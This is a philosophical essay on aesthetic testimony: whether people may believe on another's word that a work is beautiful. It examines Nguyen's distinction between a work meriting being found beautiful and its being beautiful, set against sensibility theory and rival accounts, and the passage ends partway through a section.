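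If Meskin is right, the discomfort should disappear once the hearer knows that the speaker is a proven expert. Alison Hills describes a case in which the editor of the film magazine *Sight and Sound* tells Evelyn that *Citizen Kane* is one of the greatest films of all time. The editor is about as well qualified as anyone could be, but Hills thinks it would be odd for Evelyn simply to take his word and form a confident opinion. The pessimist's best answer to Meskin is that reactions to such cases tend not to change much even when the example stipulates that the speaker is reliable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

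An optimist can reply that readers are so used to distrusting opinions about art that they go on doing so even when they are told not to in an imagined case. That may be true, but the same reply could be used to defend Meskin's explanation against almost any imagined case. Attitudes to natural beauty are somewhat better evidence for him. People seem readier to take a friend's word about a mountain than about an opera, and snobbery and education presumably matter less in judging a mountain. But it is hard to confirm that most judges of art are unreliable, since this would require an independent way of finding out which works are good.

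Meskin's second suggestion is that people reject aesthetic testimony because they hold a crude relativism about taste. Someone who thinks a film can only be good *for* somebody has a reason not to adopt a stranger's verdict. But few philosophers of art accept this relativism, and many of them still find the art student's belief odd.

Rebecca Wallbank thinks there may be plenty of good judges, but that hearers can't tell who they are. A driver can check a mechanic's work by seeing whether her car runs properly with its new muffler, but Tim can check Jane's opinions about albums only by listening to the albums himself. If he always agrees with her, he has good evidence that their tastes are similar, but he still doesn't know whether either of them has good taste.

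This predicts that the discomfort will last as long as the hearer has no independent check. Wallbank can therefore explain Evelyn's case better than Meskin can, because although the example describes the editor as an expert, nobody in Evelyn's position could easily confirm it. Wallbank can also cast doubt on the earlier case of the filmgoer who has compared many of her friend's verdicts with the films. The filmgoer may have discovered only that she and her friend like the same things.

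But Tim has no independent check on his own taste either. If this is a reason not to believe Jane, it seems an equally good reason not to believe his own verdict after listening to the album, and he should suspend judgement about all music. Hopkins raised this worry about explanations of this kind. On Wallbank's account, first-hand judgements should make people as uneasy as borrowed ones, and they plainly don't. She could reply that everyone has to start by trusting their own faculties. But if Tim may trust his own ear without proof, he can also use it to find out whose judgement tends to be sharper than his. He might notice that Jane keeps pointing out things in the music that he can hear only after she mentions them.

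### Saying that something is beautiful

Robson proposes that the oddness comes from what people convey when they speak. The man in the earlier example takes credit for taste he hasn't exercised when he praises the film *Doubt* without having seen it, but there may be nothing wrong with his belief. Philosophers use the term "implicature" for something a speaker conveys without stating it.

If the discomfort comes only from misleading others, it should vanish when the belief is kept private. An art student who believes her teacher about *Irises* but never mentions it has misled no one. Yet many people who find the original example odd never imagined her saying anything, which supports Hopkins's view that some of the discomfort is about the belief itself. Nguyen's 2017 paper reverses this prediction, allowing people to rely on aesthetic testimony for public purposes but not for private ones.

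There is also a linguistic difficulty. Speakers can normally cancel a conversational implicature. "Jill has four cars" suggests that she has exactly four, but a speaker can add "I don't mean to suggest that she has only four" without sounding odd. If the problem with "the painting is beautiful" were that it similarly suggests the speaker has seen the painting, adding "but I haven't seen it" should remove the problem, but it makes the remark sound worse.

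An example from Fileva supports Robson. A listener who says that an expert finds a violinist mediocre, and then adds "and I believe him", does not sound odd, although she is openly accepting a verdict on someone else's word. So the oddness of a secondhand verdict may depend on how it is phrased. Nils Franzén's account would explain this. He thinks that a flat statement such as "it is beautiful" expresses a feeling that the speaker can have only after experiencing the thing, whereas a statement of belief does not. A pessimist can answer that "I believe him" often means only that the speaker thinks the expert is probably right, which most pessimists allow her to think.

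### The violin pupil

Fileva's own defence of optimism begins with Rebecca West's novel *The Fountain Overflows*. Cordelia is a hard-working violin pupil with no real musical talent, who pleases undiscriminating audiences. Her teacher, Miss Beevor, is no more talented and is convinced that Cordelia is a genius. Cordelia's mother, a professional pianist, tries to stop her from playing for Hans Fechter, a famous violin teacher, because she fears what he will say. Miss Beevor takes her anyway. Fechter is angry at what he hears, says something cruel to Cordelia, and tells Miss Beevor that people like her deserve punishment for encouraging such pupils.

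Fileva thinks that a reasonable person in Miss Beevor's place would now conclude that Cordelia is not a genius, simply because Fechter says so and is better qualified to judge. This example is harder for pessimists than the one about *Irises*, because Miss Beevor has heard Cordelia play and so cannot be faulted for lacking first-hand experience. The playing strikes her as wonderful, and many pessimists would have her keep to that view until her impression changes. They would let her treat Fechter's opinion as, at most, a reason to listen again. But if she listens again and her impression stays the same, it seems perverse for her to go on believing that Cordelia is a genius.

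Fileva claims that no existing general argument for pessimism defeats an optimism limited to better-qualified judges. In Hopkins's example, a filmgoer should give her friend's opinion no weight once she has seen the film. Fileva notes that the filmgoer is relying on a friend, not an expert. Friends are useful guides to what we will enjoy, but they needn't be better judges than we are. If the filmgoer had consulted a more discerning critic to find out how good the film was, it would be much less clear that she should give the critic's view no weight after seeing it.

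Another argument is that judgements of beauty must rest on the judge's own feelings. Fileva replies that feelings and judgements can differ even when nobody else is involved. A reader may conclude that Virginia Woolf's novels have more literary merit than Joseph Conrad's although she enjoys only Conrad's, and may admit that someone with better taste would respond differently. Daniel Whiting argues that acquiring an aesthetic feeling from testimony would be irrational, and that acquiring the corresponding belief from testimony would therefore be irrational too. Fileva thinks this argument proves too much, because it would also forbid people to believe on good authority that somebody is admirable unless they could rationally begin to admire him on the same basis.

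She also points out that people should clearly defer about some aesthetic properties. Only someone who knows the earlier tradition can judge well how original a work is. If a newcomer thinks a painting looks original, but an art historian tells her that painters have done the same thing many times, the newcomer should discount her first impression. A pessimist might call this historical information rather than a value judgement, but originality is often part of what people admire in a work.

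Fileva then traces the appeal of pessimism to people's interests. When they read novels or listen to music, they mostly want to find things they enjoy, to enjoy them, and to think well of their own taste. Deferring can interfere with all three. A woman who accepts a critic's view that her favourite songs are worthless may enjoy them less, or may try to make herself like something else. She may come to think of herself as a lover of Bergman and Tarkovsky while watching popular television every evening. It is often simpler not to defer. Robson's explanation is less sympathetic. He thinks people overrate their own taste, as they do their other abilities. Fileva agrees that they do, but thinks wanting to find out what one really enjoys is a legitimate reason for ignoring a critic.

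On Fileva's account, the discomfort with deferring should fade when getting the verdict right matters to someone else. This fits the cases of Miss Beevor, who has to decide whether to encourage a girl to attempt a career, and of a member of a literary prize committee. Her account also explains why people stick to their opinions after seeing or hearing a work. Nguyen compares appreciating art to doing a crossword, which copying the answers would spoil. But someone who finishes a crossword and then checks the answer key doesn't go on insisting that her wrong answers were right. Fileva concludes that people often aren't trying to reach the truth about art at all.

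A pessimist has two good replies. First, Miss Beevor must make a decision, and she can act on Fechter's opinion, by no longer encouraging Cordelia, without adopting his verdict. Hopkins might add that his norm lapses here, much as it does for the person choosing a film. Second, beliefs that are bad for a person don't usually seem odd. Suppose a woman enjoys thinking that her vase is an antique, and a dealer tells her that it is modern. She would rather not have known, and very little depends on it, but it isn't strange for her to believe him. So the fact that a belief may spoil someone's pleasure doesn't explain why it seems wrong to take it on trust.

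Fileva sets a limit on deference. It may be right not to accept a better judge's verdict if it seems utterly baffling, as the Tate gallery's display of a pile of bricks did to some visitors. She doesn't regard this as a concession to pessimism, because people who trust weather reports would also refuse to believe a report that it was raining cucumbers.

Deferring can also serve people's interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wallbank and Robson suggest that trusting somebody's aesthetic judgement can be valuable in itself, partly because trust brings people closer together. When Jane tells Tim that the album is brilliant, she is inviting him to trust that she listened carefully and is being honest about what she heard. If he replies that he'll believe it when he hears it himself, she has some reason to feel insulted.

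## How sensibility theory separates merit from beauty

When Jane tells Tim that he is missing the album's brilliance, she calls the album brilliant and implies that it deserves a better response than he has given it. Nguyen thinks Tim can take her word that the album deserves a better response, but not that it is brilliant. Nguyen explains this using sensibility theory, which John McDowell and David Wiggins developed in the 1980s. Sensibility theorists hold that values depend on human responses, but that a response can be right or wrong about the thing that prompts it.

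### The comparison with colour

McDowell's *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985) responds to J. L. Mackie. Mackie observed that people who call an act cruel or a valley beautiful think they are noticing something about the act or the valley. McDowell agrees, and complains that philosophers who deny this have not paid careful attention to what valuing is like. But Mackie concluded that everyone who thinks they are noticing a value is mistaken, because a value would have to be something very strange, as independent of us as an object's shape and yet able to move anyone who noticed it.

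McDowell replies that Mackie was looking for the wrong kind of property. Philosophers call shape a primary quality, because we can explain what it is for a table to be square without mentioning how the table looks to anyone. Colour is a secondary quality, because explaining what it is for a postbox to be red requires mentioning that it looks red to people with normal sight in ordinary light. The redness is still real. A postbox remains red when the street is empty, and a visitor who takes it for brown under a yellow lamp is mistaken.

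A property can depend on human experience without being a figment of anybody's mind, and McDowell thinks values are like this. A creature with no sense of humour could not find out which jokes are funny by measuring them, but that doesn't mean the rest of us invent the funniness when we laugh. McDowell elsewhere describes a value and our response to it as siblings, because he thinks neither is the parent of the other.

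### Bears and caterpillars

The comparison with colour does not extend to merit. A red thing only has to cause the right experience in people with normal sight, but a valuable thing, on McDowell's view, has to merit the response. Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response‐dependent?*, summarises the proposal as the claim that moral qualities are "dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents". Gert (2015), in *Moral sentimentalism*, uses the same difference to classify theories of value. Dispositional theories explain values by the attitudes things cause in us, while fitting-attitude theories explain them by the attitudes things merit.

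Nguyen illustrates merit by saying that his fear of a grizzly bear would be well founded, but his fear of a caterpillar would be ridiculous. Fear is partly a feeling, and whether something frightens a particular person is a fact about that person. But fear also represents its object as a threat, so there can be reasons for and against it. Suppose everyone in a village is terrified of caterpillars. If being fearsome worked the way being red does, the caterpillars there would be fearsome, because they reliably frighten the villagers. McDowell can say that they don't merit fear, however many people feel it, and that a grizzly does, even when the only person nearby is too drunk to be afraid.

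Millgram's *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint* argues against comparing values to colours. A coat of paint can turn a red thing green, because colour depends on what reaches the viewer. If values were secondary qualities, we should be able to interfere with them in a similar way, but nobody can make a cruel act kind by covering it up. This is a good objection to the idea that values are simply powers to cause approval. It is much weaker against the view that a thing's value depends on the response it merits. Covering a sleeping grizzly with a tarpaulin would stop it frightening anybody, but the bear would merit as much fear as before.

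In *A Sensible Subjectivism?* (1987), Wiggins wanted to preserve the subjectivist idea that values depend on our responses without concluding that all responses are equally good. An obvious objection is that his theory is circular. If a joke is funny when it merits amusement, and amusement is the response of finding something funny, the theory seems to explain nothing. Wiggins accepts the circularity. He isn't trying to define "funny" in other terms, and he thinks we learn something about the concept by seeing how closely it is tied to amusement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* calls such views non-reductive because normative terms appear on both sides of the equation. A reductive view would identify moral facts with natural ones, such as facts about what people are disposed to feel.

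Because the theory is non-reductive, it doesn't contain a test for merit. Someone who wants to know whether an album merits admiration has to listen to it, compare it with other albums and argue with people who hear it differently. She can't settle the question by counting admirers. So some people can be better judges of merit than others, as Tim thinks Jane is.

Sensibility theory also raises the question of whose responses matter. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, argues that McDowell's answer to Mackie can be interpreted either as keeping values real but leaving Mackie's argument unanswered, or as answering Mackie but leaving the reality of values in doubt. Part of the dispute concerns the principle that if something is good, we would desire it on reflection, barring weakness of will and similar failings. McDowell replies that imagining a world in which we lack the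 capacities needed to recognise the value doesn't refute this principle in the sense that matters to Mackie. If he is right, a thing may merit a response that some people cannot give. Nguyen relies on this possibility when he discusses people who cannot see what others admire.

In *Beauty, Art and Testimony*, Klempner (2018) suggests that someone who calls a building beautiful seems to be claiming that it merits a certain kind of pleasure, not that it reliably pleases her or most people. Klempner can't see why such a claim should be unfit for testimony. If one person knows that the Taj Mahal merits pleasure, another should be able to learn it by being told. Klempner thinks merit makes the resistance to testimony more puzzling than it would be if beauty were only a matter of personal taste, because a claim about merit is supposed to hold for everyone. Nguyen's proposal removes part of this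 puzzle by allowing that people do learn about merit from testimony.

### Four cases

Nguyen thinks philosophers have drawn their conclusions from too few examples. They usually discuss someone who adopts a verdict, as the art student does with *Irises*, or someone who picks a film. Nguyen describes four cases in which people act on what others have told them.

He uses the name Recommendation for the case in which Tim buys the jazz album. The case rules out what Nguyen calls naive aesthetic puritanism, the view that we can never learn anything about an aesthetic object from aesthetic testimony, because Tim has learned at least that the album deserves more of his attention. Other pessimists can say that Tim has learned only that he will probably enjoy the album, or that whatever he has learned falls short of a judgement of its value.

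The second case, Instruction, is meant to be harder for them. A parent is deciding what musical education to give her child. Her own tastes are ordinary. She likes the pop songs she grew up with and, a little guiltily, some musicals. She is considering classical piano, but the child loves rap and wants to study that. She can't hear anything musically worthwhile in rap, however many albums the child plays for her. Then her friend Roger, a professor of music theory who listens sensitively to all kinds of music, tells her that rap is a complicated and valuable form. She wants her child to learn something worthwhile and thinks Roger's respect for rap counts for far more than her own distaste, so she pays for rap academy.

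Nguyen denies that the parent has only learned what other people enjoy. The parent asked Roger because she wanted to know what she herself should think about the value of rap. She already knew that the child valued it, and she wasn't trying to make the child happy or to give the child a skill that would please an audience. Nguyen concludes that the parent has acquired a judgement of aesthetic value from testimony and has let it override her own experience. He therefore rejects the acquaintance principle.

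That conclusion may be too quick. The parent would have good enough reason to pay the fees if she thought only that rap was probably worthwhile, and most pessimists allow people to believe that much on testimony. The case is more effective against Hopkins's claim that a friend's opinion of a film should carry no weight once we have seen it ourselves. Nguyen agrees that we treat some verdicts this way. A viewer who found *Requiem for a Dream* manipulative and overwrought need not care that her friend loves it. But the parent has listened to a lot of rap, and it still seems sensible for her to trust Roger's judgment over her own.

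She would still sound odd if she came home from talking to Roger and announced that rap was brilliant. Nguyen uses his remaining two cases to show that it would be wrong to infer from this that people may act on second-hand judgements of value but may not assert them.

In Private Display, a case Nguyen adapts from Julia Driver, a rich man wants beautiful things in his bedroom. He has the chance to buy a Turner, and artists and art historians he trusts assure him that it is a landmark of the utmost beauty and sensitivity. He studies it for a long time and sees no beauty in it. He still hangs it in his bedroom for the rest of his life. He has given up hope of ever seeing its beauty, but he is confident that it is beautiful and therefore makes his bedroom more beautiful. Nguyen finds it ridiculous to display the painting for this reason.

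In Public Display, the painting and the experts are the same, but the buyer runs a small local museum. She too studies the Turner for a long time, sees no beauty in it and gives up hoping to. She hangs it in the museum because she is confident that it is beautiful and adds to the collection's aesthetic value. Nguyen finds this quite reasonable.

Neither buyer says anything about the painting to anyone, so the difference between speech and action cannot explain why only one of them seems absurd. Testimony may apparently guide a purchase for a museum but not one for a bedroom. Nguyen first describes the pattern as a matter of degree, in which we resist testimony more when a case concerns somebody's personal experience more, and accept it more readily when the case is more public. He finds a similar pattern in language. Words such as "elegant", "radiant" and "subtle" suggest that the speaker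 has experienced the work, whereas people seem able to say on good authority that a work is important or worthwhile.

Nguyen thinks the museum case is most plausible when the director has a blind spot, an idea he takes from Karen Jones's work on moral testimony. The director might be highly sensitive to art in general but have to admit that she cannot get a feel for Rococo. Nguyen hopes she would defer to others when she buys Rococo works for her museum. But he thinks something would have gone wrong if she deferred to them about which Rococo painting to hang in her own bedroom.

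These reactions are easy to share, but the bedroom case may have less to do with testimony than Nguyen supposes. People usually hang paintings in their bedrooms to enjoy them. The rich man knows he will never enjoy this one, so hanging it there defeats the usual purpose, wherever his belief in its beauty came from. Suppose he had once seen the Turner's beauty for himself and loved it, but then permanently lost all feeling for it. Hanging it in his bedroom solely because it was beautiful would still be peculiar. It would be much less peculiar for him to buy a Turner he had never seen, on a critic's word, because he expected to like it.

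### Aesthetic trust

Nguyen thinks the parent and the museum director illustrate a common kind of relationship, which he calls aesthetic trust. He follows the philosopher Annette Baier, who suggested that to trust people is to make ourselves vulnerable to them and rely on their goodwill. People who trust others about art or food risk excruciating films and miserable dinners. Trusting a bad teacher may even damage their taste for years.

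Wallbank and Robson value such trust partly because it brings people closer. Nguyen is more interested in how much of our aesthetic education would be impossible without it. A student in an art appreciation class shouldn't simply copy her teacher's judgements, but by enrolling she already trusts the teacher to show her things worth looking at. Museum visitors likewise trust curators to choose the works that most deserve attention, since there is far more art than anyone could see.

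A pessimist could say that the student doesn't take any judgement from the teacher. The teacher points to a curlicue in a painting, and the student looks at it so that she can judge for herself. Nguyen replies that the student chooses where to direct her effort, and she could be texting her friends instead. She looks hard at the curlicue because she trusts the teacher's opinion that it is worth her attention. Similarly, if the teacher says that the next class will cover the most profound paintings of the twentieth century, the student may reasonably believe her and decide to attend.

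The student has evidently learned something that gives her a reason to act. If she hasn't learned that the paintings are profound, Nguyen needs to say what she has learned.

### How the rival explanations fare

Before giving his own answer, Nguyen tests five existing accounts against his cases. Malcolm Budd's account separates knowing that a work is beautiful from appreciating its beauty. It fits the cases fairly well, and Nguyen treats it as a close rival to his own. He finds more fault with the accounts of Hopkins, Meskin, McKinnon and Robson. Robson set out his in *Norms of Belief and Norms of Assertion in Aesthetics* (2015).

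Rachel McKinnon's account depends on a distinction between belief and acceptance. Nguyen describes belief as a passive tendency, beyond our control, to feel that something is so, and acceptance as a decision to treat something as true. A juror might be unable to stop feeling that a defendant is guilty and still decide to treat him as innocent for the purposes of the trial. McKinnon sees nothing wrong with coming to believe on testimony that a work is beautiful, but she thinks it is wrong to accept this on testimony.

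| Account | What follows for the four cases | Where Nguyen says it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hopkins: people must grasp for themselves what makes a thing beautiful | Tim may listen again. The parent, the rich man and the museum director should not rely on experts, because they have listened or looked for themselves. | The parent reasonably relies on Roger's judgement of rap without grasping what makes rap valuable. |
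| Meskin: reliable judges are rare | Anyone who has found a real expert may both act on the expert's verdict and repeat it. | The experts on the Turner are equally good in both cases, but only the museum director may rely on them. The parent may act on Roger's verdict but not repeat it. |
| Robson: second-hand praise gives a false impression of the speaker's taste | The bedroom is harmless, because nobody else gets a false impression. The museum is more suspect. | Reactions go the other way. |
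| McKinnon: people may believe on testimony but may not accept on testimony | Neither buyer should decide to treat the Turner as beautiful. | The museum director decides to treat it as beautiful without feeling that it is, and she seems reasonable. |

Nguyen thinks the cases are decisive against Meskin, Robson and McKinnon for readers who share his reactions. He is more cautious about Hopkins, whose norm might survive if it covered only some judgements of aesthetic value.

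Robson and Meskin may not face quite so serious a problem. Robson set out to explain why certain statements are improper, and the rich man makes no statement. Klempner has a related explanation of why the parent shouldn't announce that rap is brilliant. On Klempner's view, people who flatly claim that something is brilliant imply that they have experienced its value first-hand, so those who accept the judgement on testimony have to express their belief in some other way. The parent can believe Roger completely as long as she chooses her words carefully. This doesn't explain why the bedroom is absurd, but an optimist could add that the rich man is defeating the purpose of hanging pictures in bedrooms. Together, the two explanations would cover all four cases without limiting what people can learn from testimony, although Nguyen has the advantage of needing only one explanation.

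### What testimony can pass on

Nguyen asks us to imagine someone struggling with a difficult work, such as a record by Ornette Coleman or a novel by James Joyce. A friend whose judgement she trusts has told her it has something in it worth struggling for. She has accepted this, and it keeps her going, but she hasn't yet found the beauty for herself. Nguyen thinks it is most natural to say that she believes the work merits being found beautiful but doesn't yet believe that it is beautiful.

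His account has two parts, which he states for gracefulness and applies to beauty as well:

- Whether a thing merits being found graceful is a cognitive matter. There are reasons for and against finding it graceful, and people can be right or wrong about it. One person can therefore learn it from another.
- A person is justified in believing that a thing is graceful only if it merits that response and she has actually had the response herself.

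Tim can learn from Jane that the album merits being found beautiful, but she can't give him the feeling. So he isn't entitled to say that the album is beautiful until he has that feeling himself. The feeling isn't enough on its own. Someone enchanted by a mediocre advertising jingle meets the first-personal condition, but she is wrong to call the jingle beautiful if it doesn't merit that response.

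The distinction between merit and beauty explains all four cases. Tim has a reason to listen again because the album may merit a response he hasn't managed to give it. The parent wants to know whether rap merits being found beautiful, and Roger can tell her. The museum director has the same question about the Turner. The rich man needs to know whether he finds the Turner beautiful, which no expert can tell him. Nguyen calls himself an optimist about merit and a pessimist about beauty.

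The first-personal condition has to concern a feeling the person has actually had, not just the fact that a beautiful thing is the kind of thing that pleases her. As Klempner points out, people can often learn that something is the kind of thing that pleases them before they experience it, by hearing that it pleased someone with similar tastes. If Tim knew that he and Jane always ended up liking the same records, he could learn from her that this one was disposed to please him.

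Nguyen states the condition in two ways that are not equivalent. In one place he says that an object is graceful if it inspires the feeling in him and merits it, which makes gracefulness itself depend partly on the speaker. He also says that his belief that it is graceful is justified only if he has had the feeling, which restricts what he may believe without affecting whether the object is graceful. On the first version, the Turner isn't beautiful for the rich man, while on the second it may have been beautiful all along, although he is in no position to say so. The second is easier to accept, because Klempner finds it very plausible that what we believe when we believe something is beautiful doesn't depend on any response of our own, and the first conflicts with this.

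Neither version follows from McDowell's theory. He ties values to the responses that things merit, but his theory doesn't require everyone who ascribes a value to have had the response. We can know the colour of a flag we haven't seen, and a hiker can learn from a park ranger that a bear is dangerous without feeling fear. Nguyen adds this condition as his own proviso. Sensibility theory supplies the idea of merit, but the proviso stops Tim from adopting Jane's verdict. The main support for the proviso is that it fits Nguyen's reactions to the cases.

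### Apologising for a lack of feeling

Nguyen's account also explains a familiar kind of embarrassment. His partner is sure that Tarkovsky's and Bergman's films are quite valuable, but she can't appreciate them, because she only really responds to works that are at least a little funny. She says she is quite sure this makes her a bad person. On Nguyen's account, trustworthy people have convinced her that the films merit a response, and she apologises because she can't give it. He thinks she would have nothing to apologise for if she had learned only that other people enjoy Tarkovsky. Someone who dislikes coriander doesn't feel inadequate when she hears that most people like it.

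Her apology is good evidence that people learn more from testimony than just what others will enjoy. It is less clear that she has learned only a claim about merit. She says the films are valuable, which an optimist might take as a straightforward verdict she has accepted from better judges. Nguyen groups value with merit, so he accepts her remark and thinks she would go wrong only if she called the films beautiful.

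Tim might end up in the same position if he never came to hear what Jane hears. Nguyen imagines him saying that he doesn't think the album is beautiful, but is probably missing something and perhaps needs to listen to more late Coltrane. Nguyen finds this much more natural than Tim saying that he knows the album is beautiful because Jane says so, but has failed for years to hear its beauty.

The rich man with the Turner ought to be apologetic too, but he behaves as if the experts' approval were enough. Nguyen thinks he is a bit of a boor, though not insane. The man treats the painting like an antibiotic or a muffler, things that would do him good whether or not he understood them. In Nguyen's terms, he has learned that the painting merits being found beautiful and has mistaken that merit for beauty.

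Nguyen claims only that his intuitions about aesthetic testimony, and those of people who react similarly, contain a commitment to something like merit. His evidence is his own reactions to imagined cases, and he expects some readers not to share the more delicate ones. He says in a footnote that he hasn't argued that merit exists or that McDowell's account of it is correct, and he thinks the account has significant difficulties. He also points out that someone could accept his analysis of these intuitions and use it as a reason to reject them. Mackie, who thought our ordinary ideas about value were fundamentally mistaken, could agree with Nguyen about what people believe and still deny that any painting merits anything.

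## Whether merit can be accepted without the verdict on value

The hearers in Nguyen's examples do accept a claim about value. He says the parent who pays for rap academy has acquired "a full-blooded judgment of aesthetic value" from Roger, and he treats merit as the objective side of aesthetic value. "Rap is aesthetically valuable" is a verdict, because it calls something good without qualification. So the parent has deferred to Roger about value, and she withholds only the further claim that rap is beautiful or brilliant.

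An optimist might be content with that, since it lets people learn from others which music is worth studying, which paintings belong in museums and where their own taste falls short. Nguyen's pessimism about beauty matters little unless beauty is something more than the value the hearer has already accepted on trust.

He thinks testimony can establish that a work is worthwhile, valuable or important, but can't fully establish that it is graceful, delicate, balanced, wild or sumptuous. Other philosophers' reactions don't always fit this distinction. Greatness seems to belong with value and importance, yet Hills finds it odd for Evelyn to simply believe the editor who tells her that *Citizen Kane* is one of the greatest films of all time.

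### Three rival accounts

Nguyen thinks three other explanations of his cases remain possible. The most serious comes from Malcolm Budd, who thinks there is only one property and two ways of being related to it. To know that a dance is graceful is to know that "graceful" describes it correctly, and you can learn this from a reliable witness. To appreciate its gracefulness is to perceive the particular way in which it is graceful. Since dances can be graceful in countless ways, someone who has only heard that a dance is graceful has little idea what it looks like. Budd thinks that liking a work, respecting it and finding it contemptible all require appreciation. According to Fileva, he also suggests that Kant ruled out basing aesthetic judgements on testimony more by definition than by argument.

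Budd can easily deal with the two Turner buyers. The museum director wants a painting with certain qualities, and experts can tell her whether a particular painting has them. The rich man should choose a painting he can appreciate, and no expert can do that for him. Budd also doesn't have to explain how merit is related to beauty.

Nguyen's objection is about what people can comfortably say. Someone can say that she knows from scientists that her DNA controls protein synthesis, even though she has tried for years to understand this and can't. If Budd were right, Tim should be able to say just as easily that he knows from Jane that the album is beautiful, even though he has tried for years to hear it and can't. Nguyen finds this very strange. Yet he sees nothing wrong with a museum director who says she is certain that Picasso is one of the great painters because the art world is nearly unanimous,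 and who adds that she is just biased by a traumatic childhood experience at the Tate.

These speakers differ in more than their choice of "beautiful" or "great". Nearly the whole art world supports the director's judgment, and she can explain why Picasso doesn't move her. Tim has only one friend's word and no such explanation, so his years of fruitless listening are some evidence that Jane is wrong. If the director said, with the same evidence and explanation, that she was certain a particular Picasso was beautiful, she would sound much more reasonable than Tim, and Budd could say that she may well know it. Nguyen admits that his case against Budd is much thinner than his case against Meskin, Robson and McKinnon.

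He offers what he calls the normative account to readers who share his reactions but dislike his talk of value. On this account, the parent learns that people ought to find rap beautiful, not that it is beautiful or even valuable. The museum director hangs what people ought to find beautiful. The rich man knows that he should find the Turner beautiful, and his mistake is to behave as though he already does.

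Pessimists have a reason to like the normative account, because if a belief about what people ought to find beautiful isn't an aesthetic belief, Hopkins's norm and Wollheim's acquaintance principle can survive all four cases. But its defenders have to explain where the "ought" comes from. If people ought to appreciate rap because it is valuable, the parent has learned something about its value after all. Other sources for the "ought" don't seem to help. Suppose a tyrant will punish anybody who fails to find his portrait beautiful. His subjects ought, in a sense, to find it beautiful, but no museum should buy it for that reason. Defenders of the normative account have to exclude this kind of "ought", and the obvious way is to say that the portrait doesn't merit the response. Nguyen thinks there may be some other answer but can't see what it is.

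The predictive account is for people who don't believe there are any facts about aesthetic value or about how we ought to respond. On this account, testimony only helps us predict reactions. The museum director predicts that visitors will enjoy the Turner, and the parent predicts that audiences will enjoy her child's rapping. This is the simplest account, and it describes many ordinary recommendations well. When we ask a friend about a restaurant, we usually just want to know whether we will like it.

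Treating praise as a prediction of pleasure does less well at explaining why people keep trying to appreciate something. If a friend's advice to take free jazz more seriously were only such a prediction, a listener could test it by playing a few records and drop the advice if the prediction proved false. But Nguyen says that even someone whose life is full of aesthetic pleasure may feel she is missing something and ought to make the effort. The prediction view also makes the rich man harder to understand. If the experts' praise only forecast his own enjoyment, it would be deranged of him to hang the painting after giving up all hope of enjoying it, but Nguyen finds this merely boorish.

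A defender of the predictive account could reply that people feel inadequate when they can't share a pleasure with friends they admire, whether or not they think the work deserves to be enjoyed. That probably explains some of the embarrassment, but not why a person would think her friends were right.

### Merit, response and beauty

The merit account has its own difficulty. Let M be the claim that the album merits being found beautiful, F the claim that Tim finds it beautiful, and B the claim that it is beautiful. Jane has convinced Tim of M, but after years of listening, he knows that F is false. Nguyen wants Tim to accept M without committing himself to B. Whether Tim can do this depends on how B is related to M and F.

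Suppose first that being beautiful consists in both meriting the response and producing it:

B if and only if (M and F)

Tim knows that F is false, so he can conclude that B is false. He should say that the album isn't beautiful, instead of suspending judgement, and add that it deserves to be found beautiful. This is odd, rather like saying that a joke deserves to be found funny but isn't funny. If the album isn't beautiful, it is also hard to see what Tim could be missing. The album merits a feeling he lacks, but it has no beauty that he has failed to notice.

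Now suppose that being beautiful just is meriting the response, and that F is only a condition on who may know or believe it:

B if and only if M

Tim knows M from Jane. If he also knows that whatever merits being found beautiful is beautiful, he can deduce B in one step. People normally know what they correctly deduce from things they know. So testimony about merit seems to let Tim know the verdict too, and he has no more reason to hold back than he would on Budd's view.

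Nguyen's two ways of stating his condition support different readings. He says that an object is graceful if it inspires the feeling in him and merits it, which is strictly a sufficient condition but not a necessary one. But he also says that being graceful has both a subjective and a cognitive criterion, which favours the first reading. His proviso that a belief in something's gracefulness is justified only if the believer has had the feeling favours the second. The proviso would add little on the first reading, since anyone without the feeling would already be wrong to call the thing graceful.

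When Nguyen contrasts his view with Budd's, he says that his own involves two distinct though entangled properties. That counts against the second reading, which has only one. But the two properties he names are F, whether something is found beautiful, and M, whether it merits a beauty-response. If beauty were simply F, Nguyen's pessimism about beauty would be a claim nobody disputes, since Jane can't give Tim the feeling by reporting hers. A person charmed by a bad jingle would also be right to call it beautiful, which Nguyen's merit requirement was meant to prevent.

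Tim's imagined remark that he doesn't think the album is beautiful, but that he is probably missing something, doesn't settle the matter either. "I don't think it's beautiful" usually means "I think it isn't", which fits the first reading. But Nguyen describes Tim as unwilling to commit himself, which fits neither reading very well.

He also allows that Jane's word may entitle Tim to believe that the album is *probably* beautiful, which raises a similar problem. If Tim is sure of M and sure that F is false, the probability of B is zero on the first reading and equal to the probability of M on the second. An intermediate probability makes sense only if Tim is unsure of M, or if F includes responses he hasn't had yet and he is unsure whether he will come to have the response.

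McDowell's own theory is much closer to the second reading. On his view, a thing can merit a response that nobody has had, as a grizzly merits fear even when nobody is around. By the same reasoning, a valley that nobody has visited can merit being found beautiful, and McDowell would have no reason to deny that it is beautiful. On the first reading, the valley is not beautiful until a visitor responds to it, so its beauty depends partly on the visitor's feeling. That is hard to reconcile with McDowell's view that people who admire a valley are noticing something about it.

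An example from Fileva counts against requiring F on either reading. She describes someone who has seen a painting and thinks it beautiful, but whose response to its beauty is "utterly cold". She thinks this person would mislead others by exclaiming over the painting, but she finds nothing wrong with the belief. Nguyen could answer that finding something beautiful doesn't require pleasure, and that this viewer has perceived the beauty without enjoying it. He would then have to explain what the response is, if it is neither enjoyment nor simply the belief that the painting is beautiful.

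Both readings also have a consequence for unfavourable testimony, because B requires M on either of them. If Hans Fechter can tell Miss Beevor that Cordelia's playing doesn't merit being found beautiful, she can conclude that it isn't beautiful, however much it moves her. So hearers could take negative verdicts on trust but not positive ones. That suits Miss Beevor's case, but it is awkward for pessimists, most of whom think a person who loves a piece of music shouldn't decide that it isn't beautiful just because the critics say so.

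### Trying to block the inference

The second reading is the better one for Nguyen to defend, because it agrees with McDowell and doesn't force Tim to deny the album's beauty. Nguyen then has to explain why Tim may not move from M to B.

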